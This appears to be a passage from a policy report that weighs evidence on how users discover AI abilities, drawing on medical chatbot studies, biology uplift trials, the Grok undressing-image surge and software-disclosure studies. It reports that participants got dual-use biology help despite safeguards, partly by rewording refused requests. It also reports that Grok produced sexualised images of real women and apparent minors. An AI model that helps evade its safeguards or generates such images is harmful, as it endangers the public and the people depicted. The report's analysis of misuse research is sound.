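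Google has the best evidence on how much information users fail to volunteer. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered a symptom checker to Fitbit app users, and 13,917 people described their real symptoms to it between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, using either questions taught to medical students or questions the model chose.

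The researchers counted a result as accurate if the model's top five diagnoses included the one a participant later reported receiving from a health professional. All four interviewing versions did significantly better than the ordinary one, by an average of 27.57%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between questions that came from medical training (77.51%) and questions that came from the model (72.07%). Users evidently knew a good deal that would have helped the ordinary version, and they shared it when asked.

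That is encouraging, because a developer can make a model ask questions without teaching users anything. But Breda and colleagues scored the model's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it. Their result applies to the 26 points that Bean's participants lost early on, but it doesn't show whether users would pick the right diagnosis out of five.

Models on sale this summer still often gave medical advice before gathering details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports July tests of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using four scripted patients who open with a vague message. One writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and mentions only later that they have diabetes and skipped their insulin, a combination that can be fatal. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model suggested home care before the patient had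 answered any questions. Most of the opening replies also included questions, but a sick person may stop reading before reaching them.

When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask questions first, none of the 12 conversations opened with home-care advice. But the models still didn't always ask the right questions. Only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply; none had without the instruction. The demonstration was small, with one run per case and no human users, so it can show that the behaviour persists but not how often it harms anyone.

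Other recent tests also leave out human users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on how testers put the question, not only on the model. Repeating the British experiment with current models would be more informative than either. The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists a completed trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, that compares help from a language model with ordinary internet search.

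### Who misses most

There is little evidence that people with less education, weaker English or little experience of AI miss the most, though it would be natural to expect this. Bean and colleagues recorded all three characteristics, but their main article doesn't report how much any of them mattered. They also recruited only English speakers who had signed up to an online research platform, which excludes many of the people one would worry about.

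In OpenAI's comparison of countries, Plus subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones. OpenAI lists language coverage, education and digital skills among the possible causes. But the highest averages were in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, ahead of many richer countries. As OpenAI acknowledges, $20 a month is a larger share of income in a poor country, so the people who pay it there are probably unusually keen, and we can infer little from their habits about other people in those countries.

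The evidence on language is firmer, though it concerns the models more than the users. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* reports results for the same medical questions in several languages. GPT-6 Luna Decisions got about 2% wrong in German and about 9% in Yoruba, while a weaker model, Clef-flash, got 3% wrong in German and 21% in Yoruba. A Yoruba speaker is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer even after asking a perfect question. Better suggestions on the opening screen can't fix this, and could do harm if they led people to rely on these less accurate answers.

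Education may help people notice what a model can do less than one would think. Reiter's student and his Aramaic scholar were both at universities, and the scholar presumably knew far more about the texts than the model did, but neither had a reason to connect their problem with a chatbot. Similarly, a volunteer who maintains free software may have little reason to think of using one to deal with security holes.

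### How much better discoverability could recover

Telling people about the features OpenAI counted can't add very many new users. If 81% of Enterprise users have already tried data analysis, persuading everyone else to try it would raise the number who have done so by less than a quarter. But these features have names and buttons, and the users' employers want them to use what the company pays for. Most of a model's abilities have no name or button, and the share of people who miss them could be far higher. OpenAI's figures don't cover that share.

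The medical experiment allows a rough estimate of what help with asking could achieve. Suppose the models had drawn out every relevant fact and so mentioned a correct condition in 95% of conversations instead of 69%. Participants included a correct condition in their answers about half as often as the models mentioned one. At the same rate, their success would have risen from about 34% to about 48%. This would only have brought them level with the control group, whose odds imply a success rate of at most about 48%. If participants had instead supplied the same incomplete facts but recognised every correct suggestion, they would have reached 69%.

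So better discoverability would have recovered less than a quarter of the loss in that experiment, even if it includes knowing what to tell the model. Most of the rest depended on whether people could recognise a good answer. Newer models may have changed these proportions, since users have less to sort out when a model offers one correct diagnosis with a clear reason.

This affects the earlier calculation, which valued each successful use of an ability without accounting for what the person would have done otherwise. The control group had search engines and the National Health Service website, and did at least as well. Leading more people to ask those three models about their symptoms would therefore have brought them no benefit on average. The Aramaic scholar had no comparable alternative, so a single hint might have saved him weeks.

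Hints should also be more useful where users can check the result. If a model reports a security hole in the volunteer's program, she can ask it for an input that triggers the fault and see whether the program fails. Someone with a stomach ache can't easily test whether the model's diagnosis of indigestion was right.

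## Whether novices with harmful aims would face the same difficulty

In the British medical study, ordinary people got much less help from the models than the models could provide. If people with harmful aims have the same trouble, a hazardous ability is less dangerous in their hands than tests of the model alone suggest. Researchers can't recruit would-be terrorists, so the closest evidence comes from volunteers doing biology tasks that someone with harmful aims might also have to do. These studies measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than with their other resources. Two came out in February 2026, one conducted at a computer and the other in a laboratory, and their results look very different.

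### Biology questions at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biological risks. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and participants could check one against another.

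Novices with models answered a little over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those without, or roughly three and a half times as many. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which slightly overstates the change in accuracy.

Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a test about human pathogens, for example, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the researchers deliberately gave novices plenty of time, so these results don't show that a novice with a chatbot can replace an expert.

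Models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology task on which novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to find the right source, which is where a model helps most. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

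When Zhang and colleagues gave the written questions directly to the models, with a single prompt and no conversation, the models often did better than they did with novices.

| Test | Novices using models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 41% | 41% on average |
| Molecular biology | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory research) | 42% | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 28% | 11% on average, 21% for the best |

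On the molecular biology test, novices scored only about half of what they would have scored by copying a good model's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A novice who overrules a more accurate model will usually lose marks, even though many people consider it good practice to question a chatbot.

Humanity's Last Exam is the clear exception, and Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that working back and forth with a model can help on open-ended questions. The result may instead reflect the fact that a few participants found questions from that test posted online in full, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

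### Whether safeguards got in the way

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The 89.6% figure comes from the researchers' analysis of what participants had written, done largely with the help of language models, rather than from a survey question. It is the share of participants who gave no sign of having had trouble, so it would include someone who met a refusal, reworded the question and never mentioned it. The participants were also answering test questions about biology, many of which a safeguard might reasonably let through. Some had experience of prompt engineering or of testing language models, which few of the opportunists in earlier examples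 would have.

Safeguards have also changed since the study. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections halfway through it, and only 11% of participants used that model. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 block most biology research tasks, so a novice who asked it the same questions would probably notice the classifiers.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help people do hands-on biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to an equipped laboratory for four hours a day and worked without guidance. The models' safety classifiers were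 switched off.

The core of the trial was a sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that doesn't cause disease. Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that models hindered the novices, but models clearly didn't give most of them the skills to complete all three tasks.

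People with models did get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step. On cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

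To learn more from so few completions, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to AI models would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true figure under their assumptions, ran from 0.74 to 2.62, or from about a quarter fewer successes to more than twice as many.

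For the core sequence alone, the pooled estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would finish with the internet, about 87 would finish with a model, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 155. The trial can therefore rule out a tenfold uplift from the models of mid-2025, but not a doubling.

The trial was this imprecise because the work proved harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They chose the number of participants on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

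Other people had made the same mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results. The median guess was 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

### Prompting, wrong answers or practised hands

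Models that outscored experts on written tests hardly helped beginners finish the work. The beginners may not have known how to get the models' best answers, or the models may have given them wrong ones. Or the beginners may have lacked tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that comes with practice. How long the difficulty lasts depends partly on which of these mattered most.

Participants left some of the models' abilities unused. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined such photographs for signs of trouble. Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

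But if poor prompting were the whole explanation, people with more practice should have done better, and Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that they did. Prior experience with language models didn't clearly change how much access to them helped, and heavier use didn't clearly predict success. The estimate favoured heavier users, with an odds ratio of 1.39, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73.

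Hong and colleagues interpret the result on heavier use as a sign that people may need more prompting skill than they gained from a four-hour training course and eight weeks of practice. That is possible, since people can send more prompts without writing better ones, and those who are stuck tend to ask more questions. Hong and colleagues could also make these comparisons only for cell culture, because too few people completed the later tasks. Cell culture was the task for which participants had no trouble getting usable instructions, so it is poorly suited to measuring the effects of prompting skill. The finding suggests that elicitation isn't the full explanation, but it could still be a good part of it.

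The evidence that wrong answers held participants back is stronger, at least for DNA assembly. The models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. Participants who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* on an analysis of the participants' transcripts by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge can't have been the only barrier.

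An expert might have caught these errors, or asked a question that avoided them. Like the medical participants, a novice often can't tell a wrong recommendation from a right one, and may lose a week before discovering the mistake. Participants with models seem to have noticed a problem, because they came to think the models less helpful between the second and eighth weeks. Over the same period, participants without models grew more convinced that one would have helped.

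Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches manual skills that a written description doesn't. Yet novices did well at cell culture, which specialists had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half succeeded without a model. Far fewer completed DNA assembly, which required them to choose the right materials from a long inventory as well as handle them.

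*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture result gives this argument some support, but it doesn't show that a beginner could complete a whole project. Only nine people in the trial finished even the three core tasks.

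All this suggests that novices were held back partly by a temporary problem, the models' errors. Manual skills will take about as long to learn next year as they do now, but developers are working hard to reduce those errors. An illustration published with Rodriguez and colleagues' article contrasts a mid-2025 model that picks the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method with a 2026 model that picks the right ones. Better advice should help most at the point where the trial's participants got stuck. Nobody will know how much it helps until someone gives a current model to beginners and counts how many finish.

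### Studies of newer models

Later uplift studies have mostly asked people to write plans, which is quicker and safer than putting them in a laboratory. The largest is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using an unreleased model and others an ordinary search engine. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which tool each writer had used.

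The model made no material difference in biology, but it did in the radiological domain. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters before wider release. On a retest, the model no longer crossed the threshold.

The bar for a "material" improvement was high. On at least one measure of quality, the model had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an existing plan. Gupta and colleagues also found that 19% of the rated biology cases contained instruction as good as an expert teacher's. So the model could sometimes teach at that level without making novices' plans materially better, which resembles the gap between the models and their users in the other studies.

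Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons. The biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any of which would make it fail. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 such errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

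Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 errors over five attempts, and its protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by people who had used it. So even trained biologists added little, on average, to what the model could do by itself. The groups were small (12 people used Mythos Preview and six used only the internet), but the pattern matches what Zhang and colleagues saw in novices.

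Several specialists who probed Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them said this may be partly an illusion, since people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. After testing the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported a result closer to the opposite, with the model giving more help to users who had more scientific expertise and more skill at drawing out its capabilities. Both can be true if a novice gains a lot compared with knowing nothing but still ends up well short of the expert.

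Anthropic also ran an exercise with Mythos 5 on a harmless goal, defending rice against an imaginary engineered disease. Each of six biologists worked with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. This suggests that a model and a good prompter can make up for missing specialist knowledge. However, the generalists had doctorates in microbiology. Every team also had both the model and a prompter, so the exercise can't separate the model's contribution from the prompter's.

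Five teams that Anthropic called non-expert used Mythos 5 to plan catastrophic biological scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, with the least in acquiring and producing the material. Every plan had at least one critical gap. In September Anthropic nevertheless judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. That judgment goes well beyond what the laboratory trial found for 2025 models, but Anthropic based it on tests of the model and on written plans. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed were more sceptical about laboratory work. After learning the trial's result, they gave a median forecast that 7% of people with models would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026.

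### Attacks on software

The former employee who wants to break into his old firm's website doesn't need manual skill or a laboratory. If a model gives him faulty code, he finds out within seconds and can paste the error message back. So wrong answers should slow him less than they slowed the people assembling DNA, who might wait days to learn that they had made the wrong choice.

Quick feedback helps defenders less than attackers, because an attacker can see when an attack fails, while a bad patch can look fine until somebody attacks it. *Helpful or Harmful? (2026)* describes a controlled study of developers repairing security flaws with and without a language model. It hypothesizes that the model will save them time and feel helpful but leave the software less secure. It cites earlier studies in which people with AI assistants tended to write less secure code while feeling more confident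 about it. A volunteer who maintains free software could therefore get less from the same model than an equally inexperienced attacker.

That is an argument from how the work is done. It needs testing on people, and AISI tested only the model.

### How far volunteers resemble misusers

A senior author on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), says that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that nobody yet knows whether they overestimate or underestimate what would happen outside the trial. Volunteers differ from misusers in ways that could cause either error.

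The trial's participants weren't allowed to work or study outside their sessions, post questions on forums or message anyone who might help. A person with harmful aims could do all of these things and could continue for longer than eight weeks. He might also want to succeed much more than someone working for an hourly wage and a bonus.

On the other hand, Hong and colleagues gave their participants a laboratory, the materials and simplified versions of some tasks. A misuser would have to obtain everything himself without attracting attention, then combine the separate tasks into one project. For an amateur working alone, these obstacles probably outweigh the freedom to do homework. They matter much less to an organised group, and people with real expertise are a different case.

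### What the results do for each policy

In the earlier formula, expected harm depends on the share of people who think of an ability and the share of those people who then succeed. Judging by the biology studies, the second share looks low for amateurs doing laboratory work.

This weakens the case for silence where novices are concerned, though supporters of silence might welcome it as proof that people who stumble on an ability can't do much with it. If opportunists mostly fail after thinking of the ability, hiding it from them prevents few successes. The trial gave 77 novices access to models and recorded no extra completions. Supporters can fairly reply that one success might be catastrophic, that the trial doesn't rule out a doubling of the completion rate, and that someone who picks up an idea today will still remember it when a better model arrives.

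Opponents of obscurity can point to the large gains on written questions, which legitimate beginners would share. But they can't claim that obscurity hinders legitimate beginners but not misusers who are also beginners, because both groups overlook help available from the model and accept its mistakes.

Supporters of restricted access can cite Zhang and colleagues' study, whose participants rarely complained about the safeguards of 2025, as a reason to build stronger ones. They can also cite Amazon's results, which suggest that a developer can test one subject at a time and tighten the rules where uplift appears, without making the model less useful in other subjects. The laboratory trial had no barriers, so it can't show whether they work.

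None of these studies shows how many people would have thought of using a model on their own. Zhang and colleagues encouraged participants to use the models. Hong and colleagues left participants free to choose, but first trained them and gave them a laptop whose home page led to the models. Some participants still barely used them. A novice planning harm at home has had no training session or assigned task, and may never think of using a chatbot to help with his plans, even if he already uses one for everyday tasks such as writing cover letters.

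## What happens to misuse when an ability becomes easy to see

A product can make people aware of a harmful use they would not have thought of. At the end of 2025, the social network X made it much easier to see that Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, could alter photographs of real people. Several groups counted the images that followed, so the episode is the closest thing to a natural experiment on visibility and misuse.

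### The Grok images

Grok could edit photos to remove women's clothes long before this ability became notorious. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind sexual images made without consent, cites a May 2025 article in 404 Media about Grok doing this publicly on X. A user replied to someone's photo with a request that mentioned Grok's account, and the account posted the altered picture underneath. In August, according to TechSpot, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" designed for sexual content.

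On 29 December X introduced a feature that let users edit a posted image with one click. Two days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) compared the nine days before his posts with the nine days starting with them. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the first period and more than 4.4 million in the second, about 14 times as many.

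Those totals include harmless images, and the reporters didn't estimate how many of the earlier ones were sexualised. For the later period, they used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Even if every earlier image had been a sexualised image of a woman, the number of such images would have grown nearly sixfold.

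X then restricted the ability in two steps. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that by 9 January Grok was telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, which had been free up to a daily limit. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

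### What the counts include

The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated in the 11 days from 29 December, and sorted them with an AI tool. The tool classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, according to a table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. From this, CCDH estimated that Grok had generated about 3.0 million sexualised images. It also found 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

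If the sample was random, sampling error would change the total by only about 30,000 either way, and the figure for children by about 4,500. Mistakes by the AI tool or the definition used could matter more. The definition covers photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, with sexual fluids, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, so it would include an ordinary beach picture.

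CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented people that Grok made from text alone. It also couldn't tell who had consented. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, noticed that adult performers, for example, were asking Grok to undress their own pictures because the trend brought them attention. The 3.0 million figure is an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of victims is unknown.

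But most requests probably did concern other people. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. These figures cover requests of every kind, and only about a quarter clearly asked for images. But among those that did, words such as "her", "remove" and "bikini" were prominent.

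CCDH campaigns against online hate, and Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. CCDH's estimate has independent support, because the Times reached a similar figure for women with a different method. According to Newswav, almost two million of CCDH's estimated 3.0 million showed women.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. The Times's estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour and CCDH's at about 11,400. Fortune (2026) adds that five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour in Oh's analysis, so by any of the three counts X had become a far larger source than the sites built for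 the purpose.

### Which changes helped people discover the ability

The button is only one of several possible causes of the increase, and some of the others had little to do with discoverability.

| Change | Effect on a potential misuser | Part of discoverability? |
|---|---|---|
| A visible button | Shows that Grok can alter the photograph on the screen | Yes |
| Fewer steps | Saves effort, even for someone who already knew | Mostly no |
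| Results on public display | Prove that it works and supply wording to copy, but also provide an audience | Partly |
| Promotion by the owner | Spreads the news, but may also suggest that the company approves | Partly |
| Weak safeguards | Let a plain request succeed | No |

The timing gives a rough idea of how much the button increased image generation before Musk's posts. CCDH's period starts two days before the Times's second period and ends at about the same time. If their totals are comparable, 29 and 30 December account for at most about 220,000 images, or 110,000 a day. The average over the next nine days was about 490,000 a day, so most of the increase came after Musk's posts. That doesn't prove he caused it, since a new feature takes time to spread and people had also begun to copy one another.

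The button may also not explain the whole increase. The Times counted images that Grok's account posted, usually in answer to a typed request, but people could use the button without typing a public request to the account. Much of the counted increase may therefore have come from typed requests, which had worked since at least May. If so, the button mattered mainly because it drew attention to the ability, or hardly mattered at all.

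Public display was probably a powerful cause of the misuse. When someone asks Grok in a reply to alter a picture, everyone reading the conversation can see both the request and the result. Each successful request becomes an example prompt, shown next to a photograph that readers can try it on. It removes the same obstacles as an example on an opening screen. A developer that leaves an ability out of its own suggestions can still lose control of how easily people discover it if its product publishes users' requests.

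However, public display also changes what a misuser gains. A man who wants to humiliate a woman in front of her followers can do so by posting the image under her photograph, but not by keeping it on his own computer. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told the Times that earlier undressing tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Only part of that difference is about people finding out what Grok could do.

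Some committed users had found the trick earlier and wanted it to stay obscure. Indicator quotes one on the messaging service Telegram who complained that too many people were using Grok under women's posts and would spoil it. He thought it "should be done in private groups". As he feared, heavy public use led to the restrictions. When an ability stays obscure, a smaller group can misuse it undisturbed for a long time, and supporters of silence need to take that harm into account.

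AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) notes that users didn't have to bypass safeguards, because simple requests worked. Indicator cites a CNN report that Musk had complained at a meeting before the surge about restrictions on Grok's image tools. If xAI loosened the restrictions around then, some of the extra images may be ones that Grok would have refused to make in November.

In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience points out that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards, were much less visibly abused at scale than Grok. That suggests safeguards made a large difference, but ChatGPT, unlike Grok, doesn't post its pictures under other people's photographs, and private abuse is harder to see. Wired found that people had also used OpenAI's and Google's chatbots to make abusive images.

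In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, visibility raised the share of opportunists who think of an ability from 2% to 20%. The Grok figures make a jump that large look possible, but they are counts of images, not people, and combine the effects of all five changes. A few thousand people making hundreds of images each could produce about as many as a million people making a few each. CIR found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial share of the abuse. Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, so more than a handful of accounts were involved, though a sample understates how many images the heaviest users made.

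### What happened after the restrictions

The paid limit, which required a subscription costing $8 a month, is useful evidence because it changed access to the ability while people still knew about it. By 9 January, newspapers all over the world had described what Grok could do. Star Tribune's *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* nevertheless reported a "noticeable decline" in explicit images that day, and Conger and colleagues say the limit significantly reduced the number of images on X.

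According to AI Forensics, paying users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, output would have fallen by 78%. A small fee, attached to an account that X could trace, seems to have put off most casual users even though they knew what to ask for. This is evidence for the theory that small inconveniences stop opportunists, and it shows that the inconvenience can be something other than not knowing about the ability.

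The kind of image also changed. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half the images in its first sample showed people in minimal clothing, and that the share fell below 10% by 13–14 January. X announced its block only on the 14th, so most of the drop probably came before that. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. Paying customers may also have behaved better because their accounts were tied to their payment details, and the craze may have been fading, as Indicator had expected.

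All these figures are for X, where outsiders could count the images. Grok's separate app remained free when X introduced the paid limit, and AI Forensics found that the app and website produced far more explicit images than X did, including full nudity and sexual acts. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports a mid-January analysis in which an overwhelming majority of the user-generated content showed nudity or sexual activity. The figure for X was under 10%, and the difference presumably reflects where the researchers looked. Some misuse may have moved to places where outsiders couldn't count it, so the counts on X can't show how much misuse fell overall.

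The block only partly worked. After it took effect, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Nine Reuters reporters then ran dozens of prompts, and Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) concludes from their results that the core pattern of abuse remained.

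Even so, the block targeted misuse more precisely than hiding the editing feature would have. About a third of the images in CCDH's sample were not sexualised, which suggests some 1.6 million such images in 11 days. Most of the people who made them could have kept a visible editing button if Grok had refused to undress strangers from the start.

### Attacks on software flaws before and after disclosure

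Making sexualised images takes no skill and gives a result within seconds, so visibility should affect it more than almost any other kind of misuse. Exploiting software flaws is harder and has a longer record. Researchers can track how a flaw is exploited both while it is secret and after someone publishes it.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded traffic to 14 honeypots in nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic reaching them is suspicious. The researchers matched this traffic to known signs of attacks on 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. They counted a flaw as secret until someone published it, even if some attackers already knew about it.

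On average, secret flaws drew 0.55 attacks per computer per day, and published flaws without a patch drew 0.45. This comparison may understate how much secrecy helped, because every secret flaw in the database later became public, and attacks are one reason people discover flaws. The sample leaves out flaws that stayed secret because nobody ever found or used them.

Arora and colleagues therefore compared how attacks on published and secret flaws changed from one period to the next. On that measure, publication added an average of 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Three of the eight comparisons account for nearly all of this increase, and one of the three appears to have the wrong sign. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the results table shows a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign cuts the average to about 0.25.

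A second estimate, which allowed for lasting differences between flaws, put the increase at about 0.11 attacks a day. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study, so both figures depend on a small number of cases. Disclosure probably increased attacks, but the data are too limited to show by how much.

Arora and colleagues warn that honeypot data may over-represent trivial attacks and can't capture attacks aimed at a particular organisation. The study is therefore better evidence about indiscriminate attackers than about skilled ones with a chosen target.

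In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) describe a 2012 study that detected some skilled attackers using zero-day attacks, which exploit undisclosed flaws. They started with flaws that had since been disclosed, identified files that exploited them, and searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to find when each file first appeared. They counted a zero-day attack if anyone had downloaded a file before the flaw it exploited was disclosed.

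Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were publicly known, 11 of which nobody had linked to zero-day attacks. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case for two and a half years. Fifteen of the flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the number of new malicious files exploiting each flaw grew by between 183 and 85,000 a day, and the researchers put the increase in the volume of attacks at up to 100,000 times.

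Both sides of the argument over obscurity can cite this pattern. Skilled attackers exploited the hidden flaws against a few targets for months, and many more attackers exploited them once they were public. But secrecy didn't always limit the damage. The Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

The figure of 100,000 is an upper limit, and selection probably inflates the typical increase. The study includes only flaws that attackers had already used successfully and that someone then found, which are the ones other criminals would most want to exploit. People are also more likely to notice an attack that is spreading quickly, so growth can lead to disclosure as well as result from it. Criminals repackage the same code to evade detection, so different files are not necessarily separate attacks, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging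 alone could explain so large an increase.

Total harm depends partly on whether disclosure creates attacks or only brings them forward. In the study mentioned earlier, the total volume of attacks did not differ between full and limited disclosure, according to a summary in Temple University's *MIS 9003*. Under full disclosure, attackers were more active early in a flaw's life and lost interest sooner. Every flaw in the study became public in some form, so the study doesn't compare disclosure with keeping flaws secret.

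Attacks can decline partly because people repair their systems, but attackers also learn from patches. In the honeypot data, the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, and 16 days after when a patch came out at the same time. Where an AI ability has no equivalent of a patch, misuse is less likely to decline after the first rush. Grok's image editing was closer to software in this respect, because xAI could change what the model would do.

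### Announcements without access

Musk's bikini picture advertised an ability that anyone on X could use at once. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without giving the public access, so anyone inspired by the announcement would have to try other models. The Grok counts and the software studies can't show how many people would do that, because in both cases attackers could use what they had just learned about.

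Developers could use their own records to measure whether an announcement attracts misusers. They would need daily counts of requests for help attacking software, made to models that were already public, from well before 7 April 2026 until well after it. Counting people separately from requests would show whether newcomers had arrived or existing users had become more active. Refused requests are useful too, because they still show that someone had the idea. A company with good safeguards could therefore detect the effect before the misusers do much harm.

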